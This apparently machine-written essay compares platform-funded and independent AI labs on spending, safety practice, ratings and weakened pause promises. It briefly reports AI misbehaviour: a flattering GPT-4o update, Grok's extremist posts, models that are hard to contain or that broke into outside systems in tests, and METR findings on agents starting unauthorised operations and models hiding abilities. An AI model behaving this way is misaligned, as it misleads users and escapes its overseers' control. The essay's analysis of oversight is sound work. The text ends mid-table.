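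The skill of head office therefore matters a great deal. *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (Scharfstein and Stein, 2000) examines the opposite possibility, that companies spend too much on some divisions and too little on others.

### When the oil price fell

It is hard to test whether one business's money affects another's spending, because both may respond to the same events. If an advertising company cuts its AI budget in a recession, it may be short of cash, or it may expect fewer customers for AI. *Cash Flow and Investment* (Lamont, 1997) avoided this problem by studying oil companies that also owned unrelated businesses. The 1986 collapse in the oil price reduced these companies' income but shouldn't have changed the prospects of their non-oil businesses much.

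Lamont compared investment in 39 non-oil units of 26 oil companies with the median for each unit's industry. The companies cut investment in these units significantly more than the industry median. The average cut was about 1.5% of a unit's sales. The cuts were concentrated in units that the rest of the company had subsidised the year before.

Schnure (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and Investment*, disputed the explanation. He argued that a company newly short of cash should cut investment by less than its cash flow falls. For example, a company with cash flow of 100 might want to invest 80. If its cash flow drops to 70, it has to cut investment by 10, although it has lost 30. Only 12 of Lamont's 26 companies fitted that pattern:

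| Change from 1985 to 1986 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Cash flow rose, but investment fell | 6 |
| Cash flow fell, but investment rose | 1 |
| Investment fell by much more than cash flow | 7 |
| Investment fell by less than cash flow | 12 |

Many of the companies were also rich. As a group they held $31.5 billion in cash and securities, over 25% more than a year earlier, and more than half of them bought back shares in 1986. Schnure found only two that were clearly short of money, and those two had probably been short the year before too.

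Schnure's figures make it unlikely that most of these companies ran out of money for their non-oil units, but they don't explain why the subsidised units suffered most. Head offices may have become less generous when oil profits fell, which is consistent with Schnure's evidence that cuts exceeded the fall in cash. If so, a bad year in advertising could lead to cuts at an AI lab even while its parent still had plenty of cash. This hasn't happened at Alibaba, where the lab's loss barely changed while the food-delivery price war was destroying e-commerce profits.

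Independent labs get their first money from venture capital instead. Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, studied a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies. Investors paid in stages, gathered information between payments, and could stop paying if a company seemed unlikely to go public. They checked more often on companies that spent heavily on research and owned little they could sell, as young AI labs typically do.

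Paying in stages limits losses, but it also makes investors more willing to fund projects that will probably fail. For example, a project might cost 100 and have a one-in-five chance of earning 300. An investor who pays everything at the start expects to lose 40. If spending the first 10 shows whether the project works, the investor pays the other 90 only one time in five. The expected cost falls to 28, which is less than the expected earnings of 60, so the project is worth trying.

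The investors Gompers studied stopped funding companies that looked unlikely to make money. An investor who acted the same way would stop funding a dangerous AI project only if the danger also threatened the return.

### Four predictions about safety and spending

These theories, together with what the parent companies sell, lead to four predictions. Two make platform-funded labs look safer, and two make them look riskier.

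| Feature of a platform-funded lab | Predicted effect |
|---|---|
| Its parent pays the bills between releases | It can wait until a model is ready, so it takes less safety risk |
| No outsider has to approve its next budget | Poor projects last longer, so it takes more financial risk; it also takes more safety risk if an outsider would have objected to the danger |
| Its parent has a valuable reputation | It releases models later and more carefully |
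| Its parent often earns more when people spend longer in its apps | It builds chatbots that hold people's attention, even when this is bad for them |

The prediction about waiting is based on start-ups' need to raise more venture money before their cash runs out. If a start-up has cash for twelve months and needs three to arrange the next round, a six-month delay leaves three months to show investors results. A division of Alphabet doesn't face that deadline, though its managers may face others.

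The more a company is worth, the more it can lose from a scandal. Suppose a new chatbot would bring in $1 billion but has a 20% chance of causing a scandal that takes 1% off the company's value. A company worth $1 trillion has an expected loss of $2 billion, so it should wait. A start-up worth $20 billion has an expected loss of $40 million, so it should go ahead. This gap has since narrowed because OpenAI and Anthropic have become so valuable that they, too, have a great deal to lose.

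How well the attention prediction applies depends on what the parent company sells. It applies most clearly to Meta, ByteDance and YouTube, and hardly at all to a company that rents out servers.

### Who takes the bigger financial risk

Mark Zuckerberg has said several times that Meta may be overspending. In July 2024 he told Bloomberg that many companies might be building too much, but that falling behind would be worse. On the *Access* podcast in September 2025, he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that moving too slowly was the greater risk. A month later he told analysts that, in the worst case, Meta would pause building until it needed the capacity it already had. He had told investors in July 2025 that "We have the capital from our business to do this".

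Zuckerberg's willingness to risk wasting money on AI may fit Jensen's argument that managers with spare cash tend to overspend it. He could fund these bets without raising new money, and Meta's heavy losses on Reality Labs show that it can keep funding a disappointing project for a long time. But even a large chance of wasting money can be worth taking if Meta thinks that missing out on AI would cost it much more than a few hundred billion dollars.

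Google had a similar surplus, but its co-founder Sergey Brin said in December 2025 that the company "for sure messed up" by underinvesting in AI after its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models (Search Engine Land, *Sergey Brin*). A cash surplus lets managers overspend, but it doesn't force them to or ensure that they choose the right project.

Independent labs currently take more financial risk for their size. OpenAI spends about twice what its customers pay. Meta's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 was 54% of its revenue, and the company still made a profit. If demand for AI fell sharply, Meta would have to write off a lot of equipment, while OpenAI might not survive without a rescue.

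This counts against the view that outside investors keep labs cautious. OpenAI's backers could have refused to fund losses on that scale, but they invested anyway. They may be proved right, but so far their power to refuse has made little visible difference. The platforms have also gone back to outside investors for money, and that has made little visible difference either. Alphabet's share price fell sharply after its October results, and it still planned to spend more in 2027.

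A shortage of money can lead a lab to take more safety risks, because a lab that can't pay for next year's computing has a strong reason to release whatever it has. That danger depends on how much cash a lab has left, and OpenAI and Anthropic have a lot. If Anthropic held back its new models and lost half its revenue as a result, it would run short by about $9 billion a quarter at its third-quarter costs. Its reserves, including the money from its stock listing, could cover that shortfall for more than five years. The real figure would be lower because its computing contracts commit it to rising payments, but an independent lab with large reserves can also afford to delay a release.

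### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google presented LaMDA, a capable language model designed for conversation, in 2021 but kept it mostly inside the company. After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, employees asked at a staff meeting whether Google had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI work, replied that wrong answers carried much more "reputational risk" for Google, so it was moving "more conservatively than a small startup". Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast* relays CNBC's report of his reply, and Gizmodo reported similar comments from Sundar Pichai, the chief executive.

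Google's decision to hold back LaMDA fits the predictions about waiting and reputation better than any other case. Google could leave the model unreleased for more than a year without worrying about its next funding round, and its executives gave reputation as their reason. Brin later said the company had been "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots "say dumb things".

Google may also have waited for commercial reasons. A chatbot that answers a question directly can replace a page of search results that carries advertisements, so a slow launch protected the company's main source of income.

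Google's caution didn't last. It announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT came out. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day, so Dean had been right about the risk. But people inside the company were now pressing it to move faster. Mollman (2023) describes a staff meeting in March at which employees questioned Pichai about Bard while ChatGPT and Microsoft's new version of Bing were gaining users. Google opened Bard to the public later that month.

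A year later, Google had to stop its Gemini chatbot from making pictures of people after it produced historically inaccurate ones. Fortune (2024) reported that Brin accepted the error was bad but said anyone who tested another company's model deeply would also find strange answers.

Search advertising paid for Google's AI research both before and after ChatGPT's release, so the source of the money can't explain why Google behaved so differently afterward. Advertising revenue allowed Google to wait, but a competitor then gave it more to lose by waiting.

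Anthropic, an independent lab, also waited at around the same time. It wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It changed course once rivals had released comparable models, and Claude went on sale in March 2023, a week before Google opened access to Bard. Anthropic was funded by investors and Google by advertising, but both stopped waiting within four months of ChatGPT's launch.

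The risk that worried Google's executives was fairly visible, because anyone can post a chatbot's silly answer online. Fear of embarrassment gives a company much less reason to look for harms that outsiders won't notice, such as a private conversation that goes badly or a dangerous ability that nobody outside the lab has tested.

### Meta's rules for chatbots and children

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". According to Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), the rules allowed Meta's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. They also allowed a chatbot to make false statements if it clearly said they were untrue. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

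Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the passages about children were wrong and contradicted the company's policies, that Meta had removed them, and that it should never have allowed such conversations. He also admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. According to The Decoder (2025), Meta then limited teenagers to chatbot characters meant for education and creativity, which another spokesperson called "interim changes".

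Court documents released in January 2026, which New Mexico's attorney general had obtained for a lawsuit over child safety on Meta's platforms, gave more detail about how Meta made these decisions. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reports that in early 2024 the head of child safety policy and the global head of safety both objected to letting adults create romantic characters under the age of 18. An employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, but that managers had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. According to a meeting summary, Zuckerberg thought Meta should be "less restrictive than proposed".

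Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents quoted in the filing. Stone accused the state of "cherry-picking" and said that even its selection showed Zuckerberg giving instructions to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users and to stop adults from creating underage romantic characters. One message does record that he wanted to block explicit conversations with "at least younger teens". Shortly before the documents came out, Meta stopped all teenagers from using its AI companions while it prepared a new version.

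In this case, the safety risk had little to do with financial risk, because writing stricter rules would have cost Meta almost nothing compared with what it spends on chips. The case also counts against the reputation prediction, since Meta took the risk even though Nick Clegg, then its head of global policy, had warned colleagues about an "inevitable societal backlash".

The attention prediction has less support than one might expect. PBS reported that the state's lawyers argued at trial that Meta designed its algorithms to produce "engagement and time spent for kids", but they were talking about Meta's social networks. In the meeting summary, Zuckerberg's reason for looser chatbot rules was "choice and non-censorship". He may also have wanted people to use the chatbots for longer, but the published messages don't establish that. Other kinds of companies have made similar products. Character.AI,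 which began as a venture-funded start-up, faced lawsuits from parents over its companion chatbots before it barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with them in November 2025.

In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had misled users about the risks of its platforms to children, and awarded $375 million. In August a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund to address the harm, according to KANW's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M* (2026). Meta said it would appeal. The two amounts total $942 million, less than three days of Meta's operating cash flow. The judge's other orders may matter more because they include safeguards for AI chatbots, according to Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M*.

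### Scam advertisements and Meta's safety staff

In November 2025, Reuters reported on another set of internal documents, in an article Gulf Times reprinted as *Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune*. Meta had estimated in late 2024 that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Ads with clear signs of fraud earned it about $7 billion a year. Meta banned advertisers only if its systems were at least 95% certain they were committing fraud, and it charged suspicious advertisers below that threshold more.

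Stone said the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but he gave no corrected number. He said the higher charges were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that in tests scam reports fell and revenue fell slightly. He also said user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% over the previous 18 months.

Two of the documents concern how Meta weighed harm against revenue. In November 2024, staff noted that the riskiest scam advertisements brought in $3.5 billion every six months, almost certainly more than any settlement with regulators would cost. In early 2025, a manager told the team that vetted advertisers not to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue. Fortune (2025) calls this a "guardrail" of about $135 million. Even if the team had used the whole allowance on the riskiest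 scams, it could have removed less than 4% of their revenue. Stone replied that the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and he denied that Meta acted against scams only when regulators forced it to.

The documents don't support the conclusion that Meta tolerated scams to pay for AI. They mention a worry that a sudden loss of scam revenue would upset the company's "business projections", but no such worry about its AI budget. The $7 billion was also only about a tenth of the $72 billion that Meta was then prepared to spend on capital expenditure in 2025, so Meta could have given it up and kept building, with a lower profit.

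In one case, Meta's spending on AI limited its safety work. Meta's revenue fell slightly in 2022, and the company cut thousands of jobs. In a planning document for the first half of 2023, staff wrote that everyone on the team handling advertisers' complaints about stolen brands had lost their job. Meta was also putting so much into virtual reality and AI that it ordered safety staff to limit their use of computing power and just "keep the lights on". Stone acknowledged the layoffs but said Meta had since greatly increased the number of people working on scam advertising.

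This resembles the winner-picking that Stein described, because head office moved computing from a team that earned nothing to projects it thought would earn a lot. The choice may have been sensible for shareholders, since the victims of fraud bore most of the cost. The team policed advertisements and didn't test AI models, so the episode isn't evidence that Meta's lab neglected its own safety work. But safety teams inside AI labs, including independent ones, also depend on computing that their managers could use for something else.

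### Independent labs under pressure

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic, which means that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It praised bad ideas and encouraged angry or impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025):

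1. It added a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to answers. People tend to favour agreeable answers, and the new signal weakened an older one that had kept flattery in check.
2. Its automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version.
3. Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy.
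4. It released the update because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

ChatGPT carried no advertisements at the time, so longer conversations earned OpenAI no advertising revenue. OpenAI still trained the model to please people and gave their approval more weight than its testers' doubts. Any company that wants a popular product can make this mistake, which weakens the idea that only advertising companies make attention-seeking chatbots.

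OpenAI had announced a $40 billion funding round less than four weeks before the update. A popular chatbot helps a lab raise money, but there is no evidence that fundraising influenced this release. OpenAI withdrew the update quickly and explained its own mistakes in more detail than Meta explained its chatbot rules.

xAI's Grok has caused worse trouble. In July 2025 the chatbot posted antisemitic messages on X and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed a change to the instructions around the model, which had made it imitate extremist posts by users. Then, around the end of the year, people used Grok to make sexualised pictures of real women and children from their photographs. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying users, and after several governments had objected, it said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

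On 6 January 2026, in the middle of that scandal, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. This is as clear a case as any of outsiders funding a lab while it was doing visible harm, when they had the chance to refuse. The investors had presumably agreed to most of the terms earlier, though, and may have thought xAI could fix the problem with the pictures. The case is also an imperfect comparison between independent and platform money, because xAI already owned X and had its own reasons to want people's attention.

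The latest evidence comes from Axios, which reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their labs' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both labs had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought they could solve the problem, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe.

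The report came out five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when the company had good reason to impress investors with a new model. It was holding one back anyway, which counts against the prediction that only platform-funded labs can wait. But the labs had already trained these models, so Anthropic's remark applies here. If an internal model can escape its controls, a lab takes on part of the safety risk before it releases anything. Neither lab's investors prevented that, and they may not have known enough to try.

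No comparable report describes the mood at Google DeepMind or Meta. This may be because their staff are less worried, their models are weaker, or only because fewer employees talk to journalists. Models from both platform-funded and independent labs broke into outside computer systems during tests in 2026, so neither kind of funding prevented such failures.

### Competition, founders and national rules

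Competition explains more of these cases than money does. It accounts for Google's change of course in 2023 and Anthropic's at almost the same time. It also gives every lab a reason to keep spending even when it suspects the industry is building too much, as Zuckerberg's remarks illustrate. Money seems to matter instead for how long a lab can last, and either a rich parent company or a very large funding round can give it more time.

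The people in charge also affect how much risk a lab takes. Google and Meta both relied on advertising and had large reputations, but in November 2022, while Google was keeping LaMDA to itself, Meta put a model for scientific writing called Galactica online. Meta took it down after three days because it produced convincing nonsense. Meta employees attributed the refusal of parental controls to Zuckerberg personally. Elon Musk has had a similar influence over Grok throughout xAI's changes of funding and ownership.

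Google's founders became more involved at about the time the company became bolder. Sergey Brin said he more or less came out of retirement because AI was so exciting. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Fortune (2026) that Brin had been "in the weeds, programming", and that Larry Page, the other founder, was helping in more strategic ways. Their influence is hard to separate from that of competition, since ChatGPT's success was probably one reason they came back. The founders of Google and Meta can outvote other shareholders, so their character may matter more than at an ordinary company.

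National rules can change a lab's behaviour even when its funding and managers stay the same. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023, but users in the European Union had to wait until July, after Ireland's privacy regulator had asked for more information. In China, companies that offer chatbots to the public have had to pass a government security assessment since August 2023. This applies to Alibaba and Tencent, which pay for their labs with money from their other businesses, and to DeepSeek, which began with a hedge fund's profits.

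OpenAI may soon provide a better test of the attention prediction than any comparison between companies. It still earns only a small part of its revenue from advertisements in ChatGPT. If that share grows while the same people run the lab and face the same rivals, researchers could check whether ChatGPT becomes more flattering or harder to stop using.

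## What the labs spend on safety and how they are rated

No frontier lab appears to publish a safety budget, although a lab's spending on safety would be a more reliable guide to its priorities than a few scandals and delayed releases. The best-known rating of AI labs, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), uses 37 indicators, but none measures what a lab spends on its own safety work.

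Safety budgets would also be hard to compare unless labs agreed on what counts as safety. Teaching a model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions protects the public, but it also makes the model easier to sell to businesses. Suppose a lab has 1,000 technical staff, of whom 50 study how to control future models, 100 test for dangerous abilities and 150 build filters against misuse. The lab could justify reporting that 5%, 15% or 30% of its technical staff work on safety, depending on which groups it counted.

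### The 20% that OpenAI promised

In July 2023, OpenAI made an unusually specific promise about safety spending. It said it would give a new "Superalignment" team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. The team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and safety researcher Jan Leike, was to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves.

The promise was smaller than it sounded because it didn't cover computing that OpenAI would acquire later. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023 and had 1,000 a few years later, the team's 20 units would be 2% of the total.

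The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it never came close to getting its 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

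OpenAI was an independent lab with a popular product and investors to satisfy, so outside money did not protect the team. None of the five platform companies seems to have made the same promise, though a platform company could have broken it just as easily.

More recently, labs have described losing time to safety as well as spending money on it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, after a series of incidents. Such a delay could easily cost more than a year of grants to researchers, but it wouldn't appear in a safety budget.

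### Staff and grants

The Future of Life Institute asked labs how many technical staff worked mainly on safety. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". Those staff work on immediate product safety, such as filters and defences against users who try to bypass a model's rules. OpenAI named eight teams and projects, and Anthropic and Meta also named teams, but none of the three gave headcounts.

Figures for grants to outside researchers are easier to find. The amounts below come from the Future of Life Institute, which took the Google DeepMind figure from a grants directory, not from Google.

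| Lab | Money for outside safety research |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | A fund of $5 million to $15 million a year |
| OpenAI | $7.5 million for a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute, and $2 million for research on AI and mental health |
| Anthropic | Four-month funded fellowships, total not given |
| Meta, Alibaba, Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral | No dedicated grant programme found |

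These sums are tiny for companies of this size. OpenAI's costs in the third quarter of 2026 were $20.9 billion, so the $7.5 million would have covered less than an hour of that. Grants are a poor guide to total safety spending, though, because labs presumably spend far more on their own safety researchers and the computing they use.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, plans to spend a much larger sum, $25 billion, on health and "AI resilience", including at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026. If a tenth of that $1 billion went to safety research, it would be about four times the table's total. But the foundation's wealth is largely its stake in OpenAI, so how much it can spend on safety depends on OpenAI's commercial success.

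### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies. It published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026, covering nine companies. The process had four steps:

1. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, mainly from the companies' own publications, test results and news reports.
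2. They sent each company a survey of 35 questions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied.
3. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best. The panel included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. They used written standards for each grade but decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator.
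4. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each of six areas, then averaged the six results.

The areas are risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Existential safety covers a lab's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. An A is worth 4.0 points and an F is worth 0.

| Lab | Main source of money | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
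|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Customers and investors | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | Investors and customers | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Search advertising and cloud computing | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | Advertising | D+ | 1.32 | C− | F |
| Z.ai | Investors and customers | D− | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba | Shopping and cloud computing | D− | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | Investors, then SpaceX | F | 0.65 | D | F |
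| DeepSeek | A hedge fund's profits at first | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | Investors and customers | F | 0.33 | F | F |

One passage of the institute's report gives OpenAI a C+, but its score is just below the 2.3 points that a C+ is worth.

The institute's index covers only three of the five platform-funded labs, omitting ByteDance and Tencent. The institute chose companies partly by their models' ranks on a public leaderboard in April 2026, and partly by their investment and region.

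### Sorting the grades by source of money

Platform businesses fund the AI work at Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai and Mistral raise their own money. xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX, and DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, fit neither group well.

| Group | Average score | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Three platform-funded labs | 1.40 | 0.87 and 2.01 |
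| Four independent labs | 1.54 | 0.33 and 2.66 |
| xAI and DeepSeek | 0.56 | 0.47 and 0.65 |

The independent labs score slightly better on average, but that depends on whether xAI and DeepSeek count as independent. If they do, the average for independent labs drops to 1.21, below that of the platform-funded labs. If they count as labs with a rich parent, the average for that group drops to 1.06.

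The independent labs also differ much more from one another than the platform-funded labs do. They include both the best-rated company and the worst, and the gap between those two ratings is about seventeen times the gap between the two groups' averages. A lab's independence is therefore a very weak predictor of its grade.

Even a complete separation between the two groups wouldn't have settled whether funding makes a difference. There are 35 ways to choose three labs from the seven that fit a group. If funding made no difference, the three platform-funded labs would take the top three places in one of those 35 cases and the bottom three in another, so a complete separation would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The actual result is far from a complete separation.

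Country makes a larger difference. The five American-owned labs average 1.78 and the three Chinese labs 0.74. Comparing labs within the same country removes some of this distortion but leaves even fewer labs to compare. Among the American-owned labs, Anthropic and OpenAI average 2.47, well above the 1.67 for Google DeepMind and Meta. Most of that gap comes from Meta's low score, since Google DeepMind is close to OpenAI. In China, Z.ai and Alibaba have almost identical scores.

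Some of the gap in ratings between countries probably reflects what companies publish. American labs are used to publishing long documents about their safety policies. The reviewers attributed the ratings of Chinese companies without such documents largely to China's regulatory environment. The institute gave the reviewers notes on Chinese law to help them judge fairly, but they can't give much credit for a test that a company reports only to a regulator.

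The five companies that answered the survey have the five highest scores, averaging 1.83, compared with 0.58 for the four that didn't. Careful labs may be more willing to answer, but replying also helps directly, because it counts as one of the 37 indicators and gives the reviewers evidence they wouldn't otherwise have. xAI failed to reply for the first time since the index began, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. The missing reply can't fully explain the fall, since the reviewers also criticised Grok's sexualised images and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

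Some indicators reflect the institute's own views. For example, companies can earn credit for endorsing a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, against developing superintelligence. Another indicator covers whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. Anthropic and OpenAI have special structures for this purpose, while Google and Meta are ordinary companies, so a lab's score depends partly on what kind of company it is. This makes little difference, since the independent labs still lead by only about 0.1 points when the governance area is left out and the other five letter grades are averaged.

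A company's safety rating can also change quickly while its source of funding stays the same. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta ranked sixth out of eight companies in the December 2025 edition. In July 2026 it ranked fourth out of nine, though advertising still funded nearly everything it did.

### Counting safety papers

The labs can also be compared by their published research. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, listed the labs' technical papers that might help prevent large-scale harm from AI. His list ended in July 2025, and the institute extended it to May 2026 and added more companies.

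| Lab | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three platform-funded labs average 17.7 papers and the four independent labs 18.5. As with the grades, which group ranks higher depends on how xAI and DeepSeek are classified. Counting both as independent lowers that group's average to 12.3, while grouping them with the platform-funded labs, as labs with a rich parent, lowers that group's average to 10.6.

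The averages obscure large differences between labs funded by advertising. In 2023 Google DeepMind published more safety papers than Anthropic and OpenAI combined, while Meta, which gets an even larger share of its revenue from advertising than Google does, published none.

A count of papers treats a minor paper the same as a major one and misses work that labs keep private. It is also not fully independent of the index, because the reviewers used these papers as evidence for their existential safety grades. But it depends much less on the reviewers' opinions, and its results are much the same as the index's.

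### Promises to stop

In a safety framework, a lab states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. For example, a framework might require stronger protection against theft of a model that can help someone make a biological weapon. Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all published one.

The early frameworks of the four best-rated labs contained some promise to stop developing or releasing a model that became too dangerous. The Future of Life Institute traced how the labs changed those promises.

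| Lab | Latest version | Earlier promise | Current position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | Put development or release on hold if safeguards weren't ready | No promise to pause |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, April 2026 | Stop developing a model that reached the "Critical" threshold | Continue developing it "with mitigations" |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Release only models whose risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards | Halt development at the "Critical" threshold until it has specified safeguards, but perhaps relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
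| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2, April 2026 | Pause whenever its models outgrew its safety measures | Delay as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |

Google said in version 1.0 that it "would" put work on hold, said in version 2.0 that its response "may involve" doing so, and dropped the promise in version 3.0.

Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe depends on what several developers do, and that strict measures by one lab could be counterproductive if its rivals carried on. If the most careful lab stops and the others don't, the less careful ones may set the pace of development. But every lab can reason this way, and if three labs each promise to pause only when the other two do, none of them has to go first. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

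In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said they supported having the option to slow down or pause development, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause too. All three said competitors, including those in China, would have to stop at the same time. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the labs' voluntary safety system had begun to erode before governments had set up a lasting alternative.

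Two platform-funded labs and two independent labs moved in the same direction, at least partly because of one another. This is fairly strong evidence that competition affects these promises more than the source of a lab's funding does. In his summary for the Future of Life Institute, Stuart Russell said the "capabilities race has become more extreme".

The newer frameworks are stronger in some respects. Google's now covers models that might hide their abilities or behave differently when they detect a test. Meta added loss of human control as a risk and promised to publish a risk report on each major model it releases. Anthropic promised a risk report every three to six months, with outside review of some reports. These additions count toward the grades, which helps explain why Meta rose in the ranking even though it gave up its promise to stop.

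The frameworks also leave a lot of power with executives. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and Meta's framework gives its board no power over releases. The reviewers couldn't tell which group inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without its executives' agreement.

Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek have not published frameworks. They have signed Chinese industry commitments that ask companies to disclose their safety measures and prepare for security incidents, but one reviewer dismissed these as "generic". Mistral, a French lab, has signed international commitments but has not published a framework either. Chinese companies could follow the detailed framework for managing frontier AI risks that Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July 2025. ByteDance is planning a safety and alignment department, which could eventually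 publish a similar framework.

### What outside reviewers could examine

A framework is useful only if a lab follows it, and outsiders can rarely check whether it does. Some of the best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of the company's models.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was the first to be reviewed. It concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own and contributing substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic published METR's review alongside the report. For a later report, METR (2026) read an unredacted version from February 2026 and then a revised one in March, which it expected the public version to resemble. METR (2026) also wrote two versions of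 a review of Anthropic's claims about automated research, and again expected Anthropic to change its public report. Outside review can therefore lead to corrections, even when the reviewer cannot require them.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also argues that the company's monitoring would probably prevent most of the remaining harm. The report includes a review of this argument written by Claude, Anthropic's own model.

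In October, METR published its review of that argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

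In November METR published a more thorough investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR saw extensive private data this time, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold by then. Five days later Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models.

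Google and Meta, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, took part in an outside assessment by METR, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small operations of this kind but couldn't make them hard to shut down.

| Review | What METR could examine | What the company could do |
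|---|---|---|
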